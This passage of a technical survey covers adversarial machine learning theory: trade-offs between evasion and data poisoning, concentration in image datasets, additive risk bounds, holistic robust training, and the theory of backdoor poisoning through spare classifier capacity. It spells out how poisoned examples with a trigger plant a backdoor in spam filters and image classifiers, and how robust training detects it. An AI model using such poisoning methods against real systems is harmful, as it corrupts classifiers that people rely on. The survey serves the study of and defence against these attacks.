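These rows are points on one trade-off curve, for a risk of 99%. From the first row to the last, the adversary cuts the poisoning 10,000-fold but needs 2.3 units of extra movement, or 2.3% of the length of an input.

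Replacing evasion with more poisoning is very inefficient. Solving the formula for λ gives λ = 2Φ(2.33 − b). If the evader can move inputs by 7, the poisoner needs to delete 0.0003% of the training data. This rises to 0.024% at a distance of 6, 0.75% at 5, 9.4% at 4, and half the data at 3. On the one-dimensional line the tradeoff was constant, but here the first few deletions reduce the required distance far more than later ones, so this adversary should usually poison a little and put the remaining effort into evasion.

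The curve is based on a guarantee that holds for any shape of the error region, but particular classes can be easier to attack. For half-spaces, for example, a distance of 2.58 is enough unless the learner finds the exact boundary, so the deletions only have to keep the learner from finding it.

In 10,000 dimensions, deleting a fraction 1/n^10 of the training set means deleting one example in 10^40. The evader would still need a distance of only 15.7, but the poisoner could not delete even one example unless the training set had at least 10^40 of them. No training set could be that large, so the attack would use evasion alone.

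### Two repairs to the theorem

The 2019 theorem gives the evader a budget of order √n, but its proof uses √(n · ln(1/λ)). These have the same order if λ is a constant. If λ is 1/n^10, the logarithm is 10 · ln(n), which grows without limit, so the proof doesn't establish the theorem. In the later version of the paper, Diochnos and colleagues remove the mismatch by giving the budget as Õ(√n), which allows extra logarithmic factors.

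The logarithm is necessary, as an example with Gaussian inputs shows. Each rule answers 1 when the first coordinate exceeds a cut-off, and the only cut-offs allowed are those that one input in 2, 4, 8 and so on exceeds. This class meets the theorem's conditions. With enough data, a poisoner who deletes a fraction λ can leave the learner unsure only about cut-offs that roughly λ of inputs or fewer exceed. Those cut-offs lie about √(2 · ln(1/λ)) from a typical input. A budget of √n on the theorem's scale is a distance of 1 in the table, and an evader held to any fixed multiple of that distance will fail once λ is small enough. In practice the correction is modest, raising the distances in the table from 4.9 to 7.2.

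Step 2 also has a gap. If Δ has probability exactly λ, it contains λm training examples on average, but in a large sample the number exceeds λm about half the time. A poisoner who can delete at most λm examples then can't empty the region. Giving Δ probability λ/100 instead solves this. Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time) shows that the poisoner can then empty Δ within the limit in at least 99% of samples. For one of the two concepts, the learner therefore fails with probability at least 0.495, which is still above 0.49.

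For λ = 0.01%, this precaution raises the evader's distance from 6.2 to 7.2. Large samples need much less of it because the counts are steadier. With a million examples and a limit of 100 deletions, shrinking the region by 20% is enough to stay within the limit about 99% of the time.

### Randomised classifiers and typical concepts

A classifier that tosses a coin for every input is wrong half the time wherever the evader moves the input, so no attack can push its risk to 90%. Diochnos and colleagues therefore prove a version for randomised classifiers with ε = 0.49. They replace the error region with the set of points where the classifier is wrong with probability at least one half. At each point of Δ, a randomised classifier is wrong with at least that probability under c₁ or c₂, so for one of the concepts this set again has probability at least λ/2. The evader moves 99% of inputs into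 the set, so the risk is at least 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5%. This bound relies on the classifier tossing its coins after the evader has chosen the altered input.

The basic theorem shows only that the learner fails on some concept in the class, so the learner might still succeed on every concept that people care about. For classes with enough symmetry, Diochnos and colleagues show that the learner fails on at least half of all concepts. They require a way to draw c₁ and c₂ together so that each is uniformly distributed over the class and the two always differ on a region of the same probability. For half-spaces through the origin, one can draw the first boundary at random and tilt it by a fixed angle in a random direction. The learner fails on at least one concept in every such pair, which gives the bound of one half. The argument can't give a higher bound, since a learner might do well on the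 other concept in each pair.

### An evader who can change the true label

The theorem uses error-region risk, under which a perfect classifier always exists, so the learner fails only because it lacks the information to find it. Diochnos and colleagues defend this choice in the later version of their paper. When the evasion budget is large, even the best possible classifier can have a corrupted-input risk close to 1, so a guarantee of doing nearly as well as that classifier would be worthless.

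But this choice is awkward because the evader in the theorem can change the true label of nearly every input. The expansion lemma applies to any region, including the set of inputs whose true label is 1. If the evader can bring almost every input to an error region of probability 0.5%, the lemma shows that a budget of the same size brings almost every input to any class that makes up at least 0.5% of the data. In the spam example, adding "refinance" to an innocent message turns it into spam, and the filter errs by missing spam that the adversary has just created. A spammer would benefit from the gap in the filter, but "99% of messages" overstates the benefit. Under corrupted-input risk, the deletions may add nothing.

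If small changes never alter the true label of a photograph, photographs can't be concentrated at the scale of those changes. If they were, a small change could turn almost any photograph of a dog into one of a boat.

### Concentration in image data

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for a region that contains a given share of a set of images and grows as little as possible when widened by the evader's budget. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the evader change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. They found a region that held 5.9% of the images and grew to only 18.1%. The best robust classifier in their comparison had an adversarial risk of 53% at the same budget. Its ordinary error was 12.7%, which is more than 5.9%, but a region of about that size still grew to only 29%. Concentration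 therefore doesn't explain most of the classifier's weakness.

Their search could easily have missed regions that grow more slowly. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead. On artificial Gaussian data, where the slowest possible growth takes a region from 5% to 26%, the half-space search came within half a percentage point of that 26%, while the earlier search gave a figure of 90%. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that grew from 5.2% to 6.3% at the same budget of 8/255. On MNIST handwritten digits, a region grew from 1.25% to 1.75% when each pixel could change by 0.3 of its range. So a classifier that makes errors on 5% of photographs could in principle remain almost as accurate under attack.

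Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that a learner wouldn't make its errors in the slowest-growing region. For two Gaussian clusters, they prove that this region is a half-space, which for a small error lies far behind one of the clusters, where any sensible classifier is right. Real classifiers tend to misclassify images that people also find ambiguous. When they restricted the search to regions with about as much human disagreement over labels as the errors of leading classifiers, the best attainable accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from about 90% to 82%, for an ordinary error of 8%. The best classifier they considered reached 66% under attack.

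A poisoner has still more influence over where the errors fall. To cover every class and every learner, the theorem needs concentration, which is a property of the slowest-growing region. A particular poisoner doesn't need it, because they can choose a region that many inputs can reach easily, as with "refinance", provided two concepts in the class disagree there. The measurements therefore show that the theorem's proof doesn't carry over to small changes in these images, but not that the images are safe from combined attacks.

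The theorem is about high dimensions, and CIFAR-10 and MNIST images are small. Using corrupted-input risk, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist in high dimensions only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. (They call such data "concentrated", which is close to the opposite of concentration of measure.) Small volume alone isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. If the classes' sets also stay well apart after widening, a robust classifier does exist, and it gives each class's label to everything near that class's set.

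In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, each at several resolutions. They enclosed each class in a box and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. The estimate is rough because each class had only a few hundred or a few thousand images, so they had to add flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies. Still, it suggests that images are further from meeting the theorem's assumptions at higher resolutions.

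Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nonetheless found that evasion got easier as the number of pixels grew, with every type of network they tried. For a classifier built on the image encoder CLIP, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the seed photographs it had classified correctly fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The total length of the change roughly doubled, while the length of an image grew about sixfold. The relative change therefore shrinks with dimension, much as it does in concentrated spaces, even though the data don't meet the conditions that would explain it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

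## When do the two kinds of harm only add up?

The impossibility theorem uses error-region risk. Under corrupted-input risk, which measures errors against the label of the original input, a learner can keep the damage from a combined attack close to the sum of the damage that evasion and poisoning each cause alone. The proof relies on conditions that large neural networks may not meet.

### The additive bound

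A classifier h has robust loss 1 on an input x with label y if it gives some point within distance b of x a label other than y, and robust loss 0 otherwise. The average of this loss over fresh inputs is the corrupted-input risk, R(h). Its average over the honest sample S is R_S(h), and its average over the corrupted sample S̃ is R_S̃(h). The learner receives only S̃ and outputs ĥ, the classifier in its class with the smallest R_S̃.

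Suppose the poisoner replaces a fraction η of the m training examples. Each example contributes either 0 or 1/m to the average, so the replacements change the average by at most η for every classifier in the class at once. The same limit applies if the poisoner only relabels or deletes a fraction η of the examples.

Let h* be the classifier in the class with the lowest risk, and suppose S is large enough that R_S(h) is within ε of R(h) for every h in the class. Then:

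1. R(ĥ) ≤ R_S(ĥ) + ε, because the honest sample is representative.
2. R_S(ĥ) ≤ R_S̃(ĥ) + η, because poisoning changes any average by at most η.
3. R_S̃(ĥ) ≤ R_S̃(h*), because the learner chose the minimiser.
4. R_S̃(h*) ≤ R_S(h*) + η, for the same reason as step 2.
5. R_S(h*) ≤ R(h*) + ε, for the same reason as step 1.

Together these give

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2η + 2ε.

If the best classifier has a risk of 5%, the poisoner replaces 1% of the data, and the sampling error is 1%, the learner's risk is at most 9%. Without poisoning, the bound would be 7%. The bound holds for every poisoner within the budget, including one who plans each change with the evader. The evasion budget b affects the bound only by changing R(h*) and the number of examples that a given ε requires.

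The 2η term can't be improved in general. Suppose an input u has probability 93% and label 0, an input u′ has probability 5% and label 1, and the evader can turn either into the other. The best classifier answers 0 on both, for a risk of 5%. A third input v has probability 2% and could have either label, and the evader can't turn it into u or u′, or either of them into v. If a poisoner relabels half the copies of v, which is 1% of the data (η = 1%), the learner can't tell which label is right, as in the argument for nasty noise. For at least one of the two possible labels, the learner gets v wrong, and its risk is then 7%, or R(h*) + 2η.

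Often the combined harm is smaller than the sum of the two. In the line example, where the poisoner deletes every example between 0.5 and 0.5 + λ, a learner that minimises the robust loss has a risk no higher than the larger of 2b and λ. With b = 0.1, deleting up to 20% of the data adds nothing to the 20% risk that evasion produces alone. For the learner that put its threshold at the lowest example labelled 1, deletion added nothing only up to 10% of the data.

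The bound applies only to the average over test inputs. If the poisoner knows the test input in advance, the classifier depends on that input, and R(ĥ) no longer gives the chance of a mistake on it.

### What the bound needs

The first requirement is uniform convergence, meaning that ε has to cover every classifier in the class. It isn't enough for the sample to be representative for one classifier chosen in advance, because ĥ depends on the data. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives a sufficient sample size of order

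(d_b + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d_b is the VC dimension of the robust loss. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal call it the adversarial VC dimension. It is the largest number of labelled examples on which the classifiers in the class can produce every possible pattern of robust losses. For half-spaces it equals the ordinary VC dimension. A half-space withstands evasion at x exactly when x lies on the correct side of the boundary and more than b away from it, so the robust loss again depends on half-spaces, shifted by b. In other classes the adversarial VC dimension can be larger or smaller than the ordinary one. With d_b = 100 and ε = 1%, the formula gives on the order of a million examples.

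When the evader has only finitely many options, the adversarial VC dimension can't be much larger than the ordinary one. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, considered an evader who can turn each input into at most k others. Their sample size includes the term d·k·ln(k), where d is the ordinary VC dimension. They later reduced the factor k·ln(k) to ln(k), and Montasser gives a short proof. With k versions of each of the m examples, there are mk points, which a class of VC dimension d can label in at most about (mk)^d ways. These labels determine the robust losses, so all 2^m patterns of loss are possible only if m is at most of order d·ln(k).

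The improvement is large for spam. If a filter uses 1,000 words and the evader can add or remove up to three of them, k is about 167 million. The old factor is then about 3 billion, and the new one is about 19.

A ball of radius b in ordinary space contains infinitely many points, though, and here uniform convergence can fail completely. Montasser's construction uses 300 inputs with label 1, spaced so that the evader can't move any two to the same point. Each classifier in the class outputs 1 everywhere except at one hidden point beside each of 100 inputs, so the evader can fool it on those 100. No two classifiers share a hidden point, which keeps the ordinary VC dimension at 1. The real data consist of only 200 of the inputs, all equally likely, and some classifier in the class is safe on all of them.

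After 100 training examples, the learner has seen at most 100 of those 200 inputs and can't tell which unseen inputs belong to the real data. Any classifier it picks is vulnerable on 100 inputs. Even if none of these are inputs it has seen, on average at least 50 of them are in the real data, so the average risk is at least 25%. Answering 1 everywhere would be perfectly robust, but that classifier isn't in the class. By combining such examples for all sample sizes, Montasser proves that no amount of data is enough for a learner that must choose from the class, even without poisoning.

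A majority vote among classifiers from the class works whenever the ordinary VC dimension is finite, but it may need a number of examples exponential in that dimension. This guarantee assumes clean training data, as do the results of Attias and colleagues, who mention corrupted training data as a direction they didn't pursue. Montasser also has an algorithm for a case where an adversary may have made limited changes to both the training inputs and the test inputs. It labels a whole batch of test inputs at once, with an error exponentially smaller than the best known guarantee for labelling them one at a time. The result doesn't cover the poisoner in the additive bound, who can replace examples outright.

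The learner also has to find the minimiser. If its average loss is only within τ of the smallest possible, the bound grows by τ. Attias and colleagues reduce the task to ordinary learning. Their algorithm repeatedly puts more weight on the altered inputs that fool the current classifiers, calls a routine that minimises ordinary error, and outputs a random mixture of the resulting classifiers. For linear classifiers, Montasser gives an efficient algorithm when some linear classifier is perfectly robust. Neural networks are usually trained with adversarial training, which follows the gradient of the loss to find a damaging version of each training input, then trains on that version. The search can miss the worst version, and training can settle on a poor classifier, so τ is usually unknown.

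Finally, the bound only helps if the best robust classifier has a low adversarial risk. The robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues measured had an adversarial risk of 53%. If no classifier could do better, poisoning 1% of the data could raise the risk to at most 55% plus sampling error, but evasion alone would already have made the classifier useless.

### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

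In one example, the inputs are Gaussian, the true boundary passes through the centre, and the evader can move inputs by 4.9. Under corrupted-input risk, the evader can move almost any input across the boundary, so even the true concept has a risk of nearly 100%. The best half-space has a boundary so far out that it gives practically every input the same answer, for a risk of 50%. With 1% poisoning, the additive bound is then 52% plus sampling error, while the impossibility theorem gives an error-region risk of at least 99%. A classifier that always answers 0 satisfies both results, because it is wrong on about half of the original inputs and the evader can move almost every input into the half of the space where it is wrong.

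Most of the amplification disappears for the spam filter that never learned about "refinance", because adding the word to an innocent message no longer produces a mistake. The adversary can still succeed by removing the blacklisted words from a message that was spam from the start, but that would also work against a perfect filter. The poisoning helps only with messages where "refinance" was the one word the adversary had to keep.

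When small changes never alter the true label, the two risks are equal. If the class also contains the true concept, R(h*) is zero and the combined attack can cause a risk of at most 2η + 2ε under either definition, the same baseline as for poisoning alone. The evader gains nothing because minimising the robust loss pushes the learner to label everything within b of a training input correctly. A gap in the training data is useful only if the poisoner has also removed most of the examples from which the evader could reach it. This limit does not apply to the theorem because its evader has a budget large enough to change true labels.

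### Holistic robust training

A learner that follows the additive bound doesn't need to know η, because it minimises the same loss whatever the poisoner does. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, instead built poisoning and sampling error into the quantity that the learner minimises. Their method, holistic robust training, has three parameters:

- N is the set of changes that the evader may make to a test input, such as all changes of length at most b.
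- α is the share of training examples that the poisoner may have replaced.
- r is an allowance for sampling error.

More data can justify a smaller r, but not a smaller N or α, because an attack doesn't weaken as the sample grows. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) makes the same point about any lasting mismatch between training and test data.

The method guards against every distribution of test data that the adversary could plausibly produce. Each such distribution comes from moving up to a fraction α of the training examples anywhere, shifting each of the others by a change in N, and then choosing any distribution from which the result has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most r. The probability that m draws from a distribution resemble data at divergence r from it is roughly e^(−rm), so a larger r allows for less likely samples. The holistic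 loss of a classifier is its highest average loss over all these distributions.

Bennouna and colleagues prove that the holistic loss is at least as high as the loss under attack, for every classifier at once, except with probability at most

(4/s)^K · e^(−rm).

Here s is the margin by which the real attacks must stay inside the limits α and N, and K is the number of balls of radius s needed to cover all possible examples. The number of weights in the network doesn't appear. For fixed r and s, the failure probability falls like e^(−rm). No estimate that is lower on even one dataset can guarantee the same rate against every adversary.

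The formula is of little use at realistic sample sizes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so r = 0.1 gives rm = 5,000. With s = 0.05, the formula gives a failure probability below 1 only if about 1,140 balls cover every possible image. The training images alone would need far more, since most of them are much too far apart to share a ball.

In practice, the algorithm takes a small batch of images at a time, finds an altered version of each, as in adversarial training, and then sets their weights. Suppose a batch has ten images with a weight of 0.1 each, α is 0.2 and r is 0. The weights of the two images with the lowest losses drop to zero, and the weight of the image with the highest loss rises to 0.3. A positive r shifts weight more gradually towards images with higher losses. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of its examples, r = 0.1 lets those examples count for about 21% of the total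 weight.

If the loss were always 0 or 1, the poisoning allowance would add α to every classifier's average (up to a maximum of 1) and wouldn't change which classifier the learner picks. The allowance matters because networks train on cross-entropy, which keeps growing as a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Holistic training gives extra weight to the examples that fit worst, which may include mislabelled ones, whereas many defences against bad data discard them. Presumably the extra weight helps by discouraging extreme confidence.

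### Results under both attacks

Bennouna and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a standard network, ResNet-18. For poisoning, they changed 10% of the training labels at random. For evasion, they altered each test image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1. In some tests, they used only a random quarter of the training data to increase sampling error. They compared the method with adversarial training and with deep partition aggregation, which trains neural networks on separate blocks of the training data and has them vote. The table gives average error rates over ten trials.

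| Method | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning, quarter of data | Evasion, quarter of data | Both, quarter of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
| Adversarial training | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| Partition voting | 15.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Adversarial training and partition voting | 18.6% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
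| Holistic robust training | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% |

Holistic training had the lowest error in every column. Adding poisoning to evasion raised its error by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for adversarial training and 8.3 for ordinary training. All three increases are well below the 20 points that the additive bound allows for 10% corruption. Bennouna and colleagues didn't report the error on a quarter of the data without any attack, so we can't tell from the table whether the two harms add up exactly.

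Adversarial training did slightly worse than ordinary training against poisoning alone, and partition voting did worse than ordinary training against evasion. In every column, combining the two defences gave a higher error than adversarial training alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a defence against one threat may not help against another. Adversarial training, for example, may make a classifier more stable around each input without detecting a backdoor in its training data.

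These experiments are a weak test of a combined attack because they change labels at random, whereas a poisoner working with the evader would choose which examples to corrupt. The evasion budget is also tiny. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, or 17 times the limit here. Bennouna and colleagues chose the small budget because training broke down when they combined larger ones with poisoning and little data.

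The comparison also favours holistic training somewhat. Holistic training includes adversarial training as the special case α = r = 0, and Bennouna and colleagues tried 64 parameter settings for it, against four for adversarial training and 12 for the combined defence. Partition voting works less well when data are scarce, because each network is trained on only a fraction of an already small sample. It is also designed to guarantee individual predictions, not to minimise average error.

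Bennouna and colleagues plotted the test loss on MNIST digits for small samples and for randomly changed labels, and report the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. Holistic training took more than four times as long as adversarial training with the small MNIST network, but only about 6% longer with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

They also tested r without any poisoning, against the 8/255 attack. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so its error under attack rises again if training continues too long. After 200 passes through the data, this error was 53.9% for adversarial training and 49.6% for holistic training. Stopping adversarial training at the right moment was simpler and did better, with an error of 46.9%.

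### Later versions

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the allowance for sampling error but drops the one for poisoning. It limits the average distance that the adversary moves the data, whereas holistic training limits each move separately. In principle, the adversary can therefore move a few inputs a long way by leaving the rest alone.

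Holistic training looks less impressive in their tests on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Against the usual gradient attack, accuracy at the end of training was 45.2% for adversarial training, 47.3% for holistic training and 48.6% for the new method. Against AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks, the figures were 41.6%, 42.0% and 44.1%. The advantage of holistic over adversarial training shrank from about two points to 0.4, which is no more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, holistic training did slightly worse than adversarial training even against the gradient attack.

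The new method's guarantee also depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the data. Liu and colleagues argue that this number is manageable because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 directions for CIFAR-10. But covering a 26-dimensional ball takes at least 2^26, or about 67 million, balls of half its radius. With 50,000 images and their default allowance of 0.1, the guarantee would still be vacuous.

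*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* argues that guarding against a range of test distributions is not always enough when the training data are contaminated, even if the test data are normal, and that a learner should deal with the contamination directly. Rose and Oprea cover corruption of both the training data and the test input, but they certify individual predictions rather than bound the average loss.

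## When can poisoned examples plant a backdoor at all?

The additive bound applies to a learner that minimises the robust loss, which counts an example as wrong if any allowed change to it produces a wrong answer. Most learners minimise ordinary training error instead. A poisoner can teach such a learner to misclassify almost every input that carries a trigger, provided the class of classifiers has enough spare capacity to learn the extra behaviour. Manoj and Blum (2021) defined this capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Manoj's 2025 thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, restates the theory with one improved bound.

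### The attack

There are two possible labels, each covering at least 2% of natural inputs, and the true concept c belongs to the learner's class H. The learner outputs a classifier from H with as few training errors as possible. The attacker knows c and the distribution of natural inputs, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a target label t and a trigger that doesn't change the true label of natural inputs.
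2. Draw m natural inputs whose true label isn't t, add the trigger to each, and label them all t.
3. Add these m examples to the clean training set.

A spammer, for example, might add a nonsense word to ordinary spam and get these messages into the training set labeled as legitimate. The attack succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained classifier outputs the target label t on at least a fraction 1 − ε_adv of triggered inputs. It has to work however many clean examples the learner collects, and some classifier in H has to fit the clean and poisoned examples perfectly. With enough clean data, the learner's classifier is then also accurate on natural inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

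Since the trigger leaves the true label alone, a mistake on a triggered input counts under both error-region risk and corrupted-input risk.

### Spare capacity

Memorization capacity measures how much a class can learn beyond the task. It is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs that classifiers in H can label in all 2^k ways, with one label per set, while agreeing with c on natural inputs with probability 1. Natural inputs therefore almost never fall in these sets. The capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, because H shatters any k points taken one from each set.

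For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those that a trigger can reach: all the triggered versions of natural inputs whose true label isn't t. If H can memorise at least one such set, the attack works. Some classifier in H then agrees with c on natural inputs and answers t on every triggered one, so zero training error is possible. The learner may find a different classifier with zero training error. But the poisoned examples are a random sample of triggered inputs, so the usual PAC guarantee applies to them as if they were a second learning problem. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of poisoned examples that is enough is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

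m = (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε_adv.

The formula doesn't include the number of clean examples. With d = 1,000, ε_adv = 10% and δ = 1%, it gives about 10,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constants. That is about 1% of the data if the learner has a million clean examples and 0.001% if it has a billion. Poisoning 0.001% of the data could raise the average error on natural inputs by only about 0.002%, but in this case it makes the classifier wrong on 90% of triggered inputs.

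A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The number of examples per trigger grows only with the logarithm of k.

### A word that nobody uses

Suppose a linear spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is positive. If a nonsense word never appears in natural messages, its weight has no effect on them. The poisoned examples force the learner to make this weight negative enough to outweigh the other words in each poisoned message.

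If the other weights stayed the same, the new weight would have to offset the highest score among the m poisoned messages. A fresh spam message scores higher than all of them with probability 1/(m + 1), so with 99 poisoned messages the classifier would let through at least 99% of triggered spam on average. But the learner may also adjust the other weights to fit the poisoned messages, which is why the VC dimension appears in the bound.

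More generally, if natural data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s. The attacker doesn't need to know the subspace, because a random direction has only about √(s/d) of its length inside it, or 10% for s = 100 and d = 10,000. If all natural inputs lie further than about √(s/d) from the true boundary, a random trigger of length 1 doesn't change their true labels.

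The 2021 paper required the dimension d to be of order s · ln(s/δ)/γ² for a random trigger, where γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest natural input. The thesis reduces this to (s + ln(1/δ))/γ². With s = 100, γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the required dimension falls from about 92,000 to 10,500, again ignoring constants.

The formula for m can also greatly overestimate what an attacker needs. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one poisoned example can be enough if it is strong enough. For linear models, if that example points along an unused direction, the classifier's answers on clean data don't change.

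### Classes with no room

Now suppose the natural data fill a convex region, with some probability everywhere in it, and the class consists of half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin. Any half-space other than the true one disagrees with it on a wedge of positive probability. Only the true half-space agrees with the truth on natural data, so the memorization capacity is zero. (Manoj and Blum exclude points exactly on the true boundary.)

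A backdoor is impossible when the capacity is zero. Suppose a classifier answers t on triggered inputs. If natural inputs sometimes fall among the triggered ones, the classifier makes mistakes on natural data, and enough clean examples will reveal them. If natural inputs never fall there, the classifier still can't be right on all natural inputs, because its existence would mean the capacity is at least one.

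The capacity can be above zero even when natural data covers the whole space. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label switches once along the line, but the learner's rules may switch up to 21 times. The learner can then assign any labels to ten isolated points, using two extra switches for each, without affecting its error. But to use such a point as a backdoor, the trigger would have to replace every input with that point, which is a much bigger change than adding a word.

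The proof that zero capacity prevents backdoors assumes that a successful attack can reach any desired accuracy on both clean and triggered inputs. An attacker may accept lower accuracy. Suppose H contains only the true spam rule and a variant that also lets through every message containing "zebra", and that 0.1% of natural mail is spam with that word. The two rules differ on natural mail, so the capacity is zero. The variant misclassifies about 1,000 of a million clean messages, so adding 1,100 poisoned messages would usually make it fit the training data better than the true rule. The filter would then let through any spam containing "zebra" and be wrong on only 0.1% of natural mail.

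If a classifier has spare capacity, a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor. Without spare capacity, the attacker has to corrupt a fixed fraction of the data. With ten million clean messages, that would take more than 10,000 poisoned ones.

### When robust training reveals the backdoor

A learner that restricts its classifiers can sometimes detect the poison. Suppose a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1/γ gives every natural input a score of at least 1 in the right direction. The learner accepts only weight vectors up to that length, and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The trigger can then change a score by at most 1, but a backdoor has to move the score from at least 1 on one side of zero to at least 1 on the other, a change of at least 2. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted classifier can fit both with scores of at least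 1 in the labeled direction, so training leaves errors that clean data wouldn't cause.

Manoj and Blum extend this idea to other classes. Their learner minimises the average robust loss on the training set, counting every trigger that preserves the true label as an allowed change. It uses the resulting classifier if the minimum is at most 2ε and otherwise rejects the training set as corrupted. They prove that this defeats the attacker with high probability if the learner knows the allowed triggers and can find the minimum, the robust loss has finite VC dimension, and the training set is large enough relative to that dimension.

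A short calculation shows how the learner's loss depends on the amount of poison. Let α be the poisoned share of a large training set and p the share of clean examples whose label isn't t. If a classifier answers t on a fraction q of triggered inputs, its average robust loss is at least

(1 − α) · p · q + α · (1 − q).

The first term comes from clean examples whose triggered versions are misclassified, and the second from poisoned examples that the classifier does not fit. When α is below p/(1 + p), their sum is smallest at q = 0, where it equals α, and the true concept achieves this minimum. With balanced classes, a robust learner therefore does not learn the backdoor as long as less than a third of the data is poisoned, and its training loss equals the poisoned share.

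The protection is weaker when the class under attack is rare. If 2% of the clean mail is spam, the limit is also about 2%. Above that limit, training may produce a backdoored classifier with a robust loss of about 2%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST digits with a small neural network, using an X in the top left corner as the trigger and 0 as the target label. They used adversarial training against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a range that included the trigger.

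| Poisoned share of training set | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Training loss under attack, adversarial training | Error on clean test digits, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

The training loss under attack is close to the poisoned share plus the network's 9% loss on clean data, as the calculation predicts. Results for the other nine target digits were similar, with the backdoor succeeding at most 6% of the time against adversarial training. With ordinary training, the network misclassified only 1% or 2% of clean test digits, so the usual check of clean test error would have missed a backdoor that worked every time.

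The training loss works less well for detecting poisoning, because a rise from 9% to 13% is hard to spot without a clean dataset for comparison. At that level of poisoning, however, adversarial training had already stopped the backdoor. Under ordinary training, the loss cannot reveal poisoning because it was 100% even without poison.

### Filtering and robust learning

Many defences try to find and delete the poisoned examples before training. Manoj and Blum asked whether a learner could skip this step, and proved that filtering out poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to learning a backdoor-robust classifier.

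One direction is fairly simple. Suppose at most a third of the training set is poisoned, and a filter, which need not catch every poisoned example, keeps all but a small fraction ε of the clean ones. If some classifier has a robust loss of order ε on the remaining examples, then minimising the robust loss on those examples gives a classifier whose robust loss on fresh inputs is also of order ε.

For the other direction, suppose a learner can produce a robust classifier despite poisoning. It can then serve as a filter:

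1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Use each classifier to check the other half, and delete every example whose label it disagrees with.

A robust classifier gives a triggered spam message its true label, "spam", which differs from the poisoned label. Each classifier checks only the half of the data it was not trained on. If 10,000 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and the classifiers have a robust error of 1% in each class, the filter on average misses at most 100 poisoned examples and deletes at most 900 clean ones. This reduces the poisoned share from 10% to about 0.1%.

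The proof covers a poisoned share α of up to one sixth. It requires a learner that tolerates a share of 2α, because one half of the data may contain more of the poison than the other. By the calculation above, minimising the robust loss meets this requirement when the classes are balanced.

Manoj and Blum suggest that researchers could therefore concentrate on filtering, which is conceptually simpler. But the equivalence concerns how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as it can for linear classifiers with suitable sets of triggers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that designing a backdoor defence is computationally infeasible for some classes.

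### Deep networks

Manoj and Blum point out that their results don't automatically cover deep networks, because VC dimension doesn't explain how such networks generalise. The MNIST network in their experiment has about eight million weights. If its VC dimension is of that order, the formula for m gives tens of millions of poisoned examples for a 90% success rate, but about 3,200 were enough for 100%. Large networks probably have plenty of spare capacity, since they can fit even random labels, but the theory gives little indication of how many poisoned examples it takes to exploit that capacity. It also doesn't cover clean-label backdoors.

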